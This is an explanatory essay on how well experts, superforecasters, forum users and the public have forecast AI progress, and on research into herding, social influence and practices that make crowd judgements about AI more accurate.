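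If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound. A median date 28 years too late is harder to excuse, though half the researchers gave earlier dates.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also misjudged what low scores meant. When scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a system that scores 2% can be closer to a high score than it looks.

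Even *AI 2027*, which critics treated as the extreme case, underestimated some things. In its scenario, the leading AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Todd's comparison is less formal than the tournament's. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results favour a case he had already made. Company leaders also tend to make loose promises, and deciding whether one has come true takes judgement. But his figures for the panel agree with the institute's own, and he counted his failures.

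### Test scores and real work

Most of these milestones are test scores, which may overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. It compares time horizons inferred from models' general test scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long.

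Part of the gap comes from how METR builds its tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's two-hour tasks represent two hours' work for a new hire, not for someone who knows the project. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

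A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the recent rate AI's performance on real work would be only a year and a half behind its performance on tests. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will widen, and people who correctly forecast test results will still be wrong about when AI can do a researcher's job.

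Other tests from November support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

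But forecasters also underestimated some measures of practical use. Customers paid AI companies far more than almost anyone had expected. Todd notes that most of the panel expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Test scores and sales have therefore risen faster than expected, but there is much less evidence of this for AI's ability to do whole jobs.

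### Four months of argument about extinction

Past accuracy about AI progress does not settle how dangerous AI is. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's forecasts (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

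People who reason by Bayes' rule and share what they know should come to hold more similar views. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody would score for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Another possible explanation is that both sides had already heard the main arguments and disagreed about how much to trust a long chain of reasoning about something that has never happened. If so, four months of discussion would not have changed their views much.

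The stalemate also counts against the idea that people simply adopt the views of those around them. Superforecasters spent months with specialists who knew far more about AI, but did not defer to them on the risk of extinction.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, including AI, so short-term accuracy gave little guidance on whose long-term estimates to follow. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because most of the questions were not about AI and a score based on 38 answers involves a good deal of luck, which would hide a real connection if there were one.

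There is also reason to expect little connection, because a forecast of a test score is about the speed of AI progress, while a forecast of catastrophe depends on what people and AI systems would do at each speed. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

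Suppose Ruth and Sam both accept those two figures and assume that AI progress will be either slow or rapid. Ruth gives rapid progress a 10% chance, so her estimate of catastrophe is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. Sam gives it a 50% chance, so his estimate is 6%. His probability of rapid progress is five times hers, but his estimate of catastrophe is only about twice hers. Suppose Tessa agrees with Sam about speed, but thinks that people could control even very capable systems and puts the risk at 0.1% whether progress is slow or rapid. Her estimate is one-sixtieth of his, and AI systems' test scores won't show which of them is right.

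### Why people who expect little still worry

The public has low expectations of AI and a low opinion of it. The table uses the panel's two surveys from spring 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
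| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

A major disaster here means an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters rated such an event more likely than the other groups did, and were also the most positive about AI overall. These views are compatible because a technology can cause terrible accidents and still do more good than harm, as many people believe of cars.

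The public's answers are consistent too, because much of what people dislike about AI does not depend on it improving quickly. A parent may think that chatbots will never be very clever and still not want her son to confide in one. A clerk may expect AI to do his job badly and still expect his employer to use it. In the same survey, 39% of the public thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, which could happen as easily through relying on a mediocre system as on a brilliant one.

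Worry can reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who gives human extinction a 1% chance expects it not to happen but still has good reason to worry. A survey that asks only whether people are concerned about AI will put that person in the same group as someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

Worry about AI is widespread, but people can sincerely express it when a pollster asks and seldom think about AI otherwise. At the end of 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

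Worried people seem to overestimate how many others share their view. Most of the AI Digest respondents saw a substantial risk of disaster, and they expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to be three times what it was. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of long-term AI risk. Followers on StockTwits mostly saw opinions that matched their own, and people who discuss AI risk online may likewise come to think their view is more common than it is. This explanation is a guess, because neither study looked at what participants had been reading.

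### Do herds produce hype?

People who expected AI soon, many of whom found the AI Digest survey through X, were roughly right about test scores between 2022 and 2026. Groups with less contact with online AI communities, including most academic researchers and the public, underestimated progress on these tests. These results contradict a common criticism of those communities, that members talk one another into expecting too much.

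People can make accurate forecasts without reasoning independently. If Ben, Carla and Dev copy Ann and Ann is right, all four get good scores. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety have settled on the same views about superintelligence and are right about the direction AI is heading. A critic can accept both points and still doubt this group's views about the speed and scale of AI progress.

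Four years of fast progress is also closer to one test of forecasters than to many. Suppose a thousand people know nothing about AI, and some always guess high while others always guess low. If progress is fast, the high guessers will be right on nearly every question and look like experts, though they would have been wrong on nearly every question if it had been slow. To tell insight from optimism, researchers need questions on which optimists can be wrong. Few are available, and no group did well on them. The AI Digest respondents guessed too high on software repairs, company leaders predicted dates that were too early, and climate specialists were much too optimistic about technology in their own field.

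A herd can also be too cautious. In the cascade models, a group settles on whichever answer its first few members happen to favour, and that can be the cautious one. Alexander thinks the researchers' dates slipped partly because they chose numbers that would make them sound neither gloomy nor starry-eyed. Academics who until recently regarded talk of powerful AI as a fringe interest had a similar reason to give distant dates. Nobody has measured how much copying contributed to the underestimate, or to the enthusiasm that critics call hype.

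## What makes a crowd's judgement about AI more reliable?

Copying can make a crowd too cautious as well as too excited, so one obvious remedy is to stop people from seeing one another's answers. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps. The experiments below used trivia questions, pictures of food and company earnings rather than AI, so they apply to AI forums only by analogy.

### Should people see each other's answers?

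In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer for two of the questions, all 12 answers for another two, and no answers for the other two.

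Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, which made the range a worse guide to the truth.

When errors are squared, as in the Brier score, the average individual error always equals the error of the group's average guess plus the variance of the guesses. Suppose Uma and Victor guess what percentage of a set of office tasks a new AI agent will complete, and the answer turns out to be 50. Uma guesses 20 and Victor guesses 60, so their average is 40. Uma's squared error is 900 and Victor's is 100, which makes 500 on average. The squared error of their average guess is only 100. The other 400 is the variance, the average squared distance of their guesses from 40.

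If Uma and Victor first guess 20 and 60, then compare notes and both settle on 40, their average guess is exactly as wrong as before, but their average individual squared error falls from 500 to 100. Someone who asks them afterwards is worse off, though. She hears 40 twice and may take the agreement as a sign that it is right, instead of hearing two guesses whose range contains the truth.

A larger experiment by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, published in 2017, found that the group's average can improve too. According to Becker (2018), *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, they recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food. Everyone gave a private answer first and could then revise it twice. Some people worked alone, while the others belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average answer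 of the people they were connected to. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

In the even networks, the average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who started close to the truth changed their answers less, which gave them more influence over the result. In the centralised networks, the group followed the person in the middle. Its error fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away, with no reliable gain overall. The central person could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, for example, someone who says 120 pulls the average in the right direction.

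Becker argues that the Zurich experiment had too little data to detect a gain of this size, and Lorenz and colleagues did note a slight fall in their groups' error. The distribution of first guesses also matters. In Zurich, the average first guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, because a few students guessed enormous numbers. The median was 130 and the truth was 184. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including these two. They found that concentrated influence tended to help when the first guesses had a long tail like this one, and to hurt when they did not. Giving extra weight to one person with an ordinary guess dilutes the few wild guesses that can distort an average.

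Forecasts of AI timelines have a long tail because some people answer in centuries. Taking the median reduces the influence of extreme answers while still counting everyone equally, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

Other research suggests that no single way of organising a group is always best. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that people do better by talking freely on some tasks and by exchanging only numbers on others. *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making* (Burton et al., 2024) tested programs that change who communicates with whom in an online network. The programs' effect on accuracy depended on the task and on what the group already believed.

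### Hiding the crowd's forecast

The evidence closest to a real forum comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast companies' earnings. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with the site in 2015 to hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each of these "blind" forecasts with one made at about the same time by a user who could see other people's forecasts.

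The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the true earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in 40, so this result alone is good but not overwhelming evidence. In a pilot with 13 companies, users could see the other forecasts after giving their own, and then revise. The average of their first answers was more accurate than the average of their revised answers for ten companies and less accurate for two.

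Estimize, a site that collects earnings forecasts, began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own. Over the following year, its average beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57%. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than an experiment, but measuring against Wall Street controls for changes that made all earnings easier to predict. Users could still see Wall Street's average, so the site never tested fully independent forecasts.

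Da and Huang also found that the users whose forecasts other people looked at most were no more accurate than anyone else. When these users were optimistic about a company while its shares were falling, the site's final average became less accurate. These users had influence without better information, like the randomly chosen person in the middle of a centralised network.

Estimize's results seem to conflict with those from the even networks, where seeing other people's answers improved the average. Timing is a plausible reason. In the networks, everyone committed to a private answer before seeing anyone else's. On the old Estimize site, as in most forum threads, people posted one after another, so an early mistake could influence everyone who came later. Da and Huang found that early errors were more likely to survive into the final average when more of the later users had looked at the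 page.

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed 2,236 cases from six earlier papers in which a group answered a question and then exchanged views. People who changed their answers were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when their group's average got worse. In centralised networks whose average got worse, however, changing one's answer was no better than chance. Even the most accurate quarter of participants tended to gain from listening to others. Someone who wants to be right therefore usually benefits from reading a thread, but she makes it more useful to later readers if she writes down her own view before reading it.

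### How many opinions are there?

Readers should count opinions that share a source as fewer than they appear. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) is a later paper on their result.

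In the simplest case, n sources are equally reliable and each pair's errors have the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that one source's mistake says nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistake. If one source's error has variance v, the variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent sources has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

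m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 5 posts are worth | 20 posts are worth | 100 posts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million posts are worth less than two independent ones.

Suppose a company releases a video of an AI agent repairing software faults, and 20 people post estimates of the percentage of such faults it can repair. If they all rely only on the video, their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, and reading all 20 posts gives a reader little more evidence than reading one. The same is true when several people repeat one person's forecast.

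Now suppose each of the 20 has also tried the agent on a few faults of their own. A single poster is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and half of the variance in each poster's error comes from the video and half from their own trials, so r, the correlation between posters' errors, is 0.5. If the posts were independent, their average would typically be wrong by about 4.5 points. Because the posters share the video, it is typically wrong by about 14.5, and the 20 posts carry only as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Another 180 such posts would reduce the error only to 14.2 points. One more poster who had tested the agent without seeing the video, and who was also typically wrong by 20 points, would reduce it to about 11.7 if the reader weighted the evidence properly.

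Nobody knows the correlation between posts on a real forum, and it varies by topic, so the formula is most useful as a reminder to check whether posts share a source. A reader can ask what each poster has seen that the others haven't, and count the separate pieces of evidence instead of the posts. A shared source can still be valuable, because one careful test can be better evidence than 20 casual impressions.

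### Which practices help?

The best-supported practice is to write down an independent impression before reading other people's, and the main evidence for it comes from Estimize. This mostly helps other people, who can average first answers that did not influence one another. It also gives the writer a record she can later use to check whether she learned new facts from the thread or only changed her estimate.

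Members of a crowd should be free to answer "I don't know". *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments based on the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. Groups easily went wrong on questions that have a compelling but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10. Participants who first admitted they weren't sure learned more than those who were confidently wrong. A forum that required everyone to give a number could therefore make people defend guesses they would otherwise have dropped.

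LessWrong lets members vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it. With a single vote, a member who reads a careful argument for a conclusion she rejects must either upvote a conclusion she thinks is wrong or downvote a good argument. With separate votes, she can upvote the comment and also mark that she disagrees, so it stays near the top where others can answer it. Good evidence on whether this has made anyone's beliefs more accurate is hard to find. Members who see the agreement count before voting may still follow it, as people on other sites followed a single planted vote. A site could hide the count until a member has voted, which would be similar to what Estimize did.

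Shi and DiFranzo found that few r/moltbook threads showed anyone asking for or offering evidence in the first hour. They propose three changes to sites like Reddit. When a post about what AI agents can do becomes popular, the site would ask its author to add a source or label the claim as speculative. A badge would show whether anyone had asked for evidence or linked to it. Unanswered requests for evidence would appear near the top of the thread. They also suggest that developers publish claims with stable links and short instructions for repeating a result.

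Nobody has tested these prompts on such threads. They would take users little effort, but users can link to a source without checking the claim. All 20 people who had watched the company's video could each earn the badge by linking to it. Readers might then trust the badge as they now trust the score.

Shi and DiFranzo also argue that late evidence changes fewer minds, citing a 2021 experiment by Nadia Brashier and colleagues. But that experiment found that fact-checks improved people's later judgement of headlines more when they came just after the headline than when they came before or alongside it. This suggests that a prompt does not have to come before the claim to be useful, though it does not show that a correction works equally well a day later, when many readers have left the thread.

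Prediction markets give people a reason to disagree with a crowd. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders give the event about a 30% chance. Traders can see the price and may copy one another, but anyone who thinks it is wrong can trade against it and profit if they are right. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities directly and score them for accuracy. Metaculus also hides the crowd's forecast on new questions for a time so that early forecasters can't copy it.

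In a 2017 study, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. It was less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and that was then pushed further from 50%. Keeping records of individual forecasters therefore helped make the crowd more accurate than the market, at least on questions that resolved within months.

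Prediction market prices are harder to interpret for distant events. Suppose traders are 90% sure that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2036, and the market pays no interest. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, they would pay only about 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 in ten years. A reader who took that price as a probability would think the traders saw the milestone as only slightly more likely than not. The wording of a contract also matters. Whether a contract about AGI pays out depends on the test the market's rules use to decide that AGI has arrived, which may be much easier or harder to meet than what the reader has in mind.

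Public scoring of past claims applies the same idea to people who don't bet. Todd's scorecard of AI forecasts is an example, and Cotra partly did this for herself when she publicly withdrew her forecast. The argument for scoring is that influence should go to people who have been right. Pilgrim and Becker show mathematically that a group usually becomes more accurate when its members' influence follows their accuracy more closely than it follows their nearness to the group's average. On Estimize, influence did not follow accuracy at all.

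Scores based on commentators' past claims need many resolved claims to be reliable. If one commentator is right about 70% of yes-or-no claims and another about 60%, the worse one has about a 40% chance of scoring at least as well after ten claims each, and about an 8% chance after 100. The scorer also has to include claims made by people they like and claims that turned out to be dull. Giving the best scorers too much weight is also a mistake, because the most accurate member of a group can still be less accurate than the average of the group's judgements.

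The practices are useful to different people in different ways:

| Practice | For a citizen | For an investor | For a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing down a view first | She can see whether a thread informed her or only swayed her | She can see whether she wants to buy because of facts or excitement | Colleagues can combine first answers without counting one twice |
| Separate votes for quality and agreement | She can find good arguments that most members reject | She can find the best case against a share she owns | Unpopular criticism of her work stays visible |
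| Evidence prompts (untested) | She can see whether anyone has offered a source | She can check a claim's origin before trading on it | She learns which of her claims people want to check |
| Markets and forecasting platforms | She gets a dated probability to compare with the headlines | She can separate a bet on AI from a bet on one company | She has a baseline that her own forecast should beat |
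| Public scoring | She can discount people who are often wrong | She can check whether an analyst has done better than luck | She finds out which way her own errors lean |

### When should people defer?

Working independently has drawbacks for the individual, as it did for the blind forecasters on Estimize. It also doesn't remove biases. *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias* (Isch and Centola, 2026) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. People who exchanged information in structured networks corrected this bias, while isolated people did not change. Someone whose first contact with AI forecasting was a headline about 2027 may need other people to move her away from that date.

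How much a person should defer to a group depends on how accurate each is. If their errors are independent, she should weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Suppose Wes, who follows AI casually, estimates the percentage of office tasks that AI will do next year, and his estimates are typically wrong by 20 points. An expert panel's average is typically wrong by 5. Squaring these errors gives variances of 400 and 25, so he should give his own estimate a weight of 25/425, or about 6%, and give the rest to the panel's.

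Xenia works in AI and her estimates are typically wrong by 5 points, while the average estimate on her favourite forum is typically wrong by 10. If their errors are independent, she should give the forum a weight of 20%, which reduces her typical error to about 4.5 points. Weighting both equally would raise it to 5.6, which is worse than ignoring the forum. Pilgrim and Becker point out that under these assumptions even an expert should give a less accurate group some weight. The gain is smaller if Xenia and the forum rely on the same evidence, because the forum's estimate then adds less new information.

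Deference makes most sense when others have evidence that outsiders cannot get. METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data, and a forum member's independent thinking could not reproduce what they learned. Outsiders should take METR's estimate seriously, along with its wide range of uncertainty. An AI company's employee may also deserve deference on how well an unreleased model writes software, but much less on whether society will adapt to it, because early access to the model helps little with that question.
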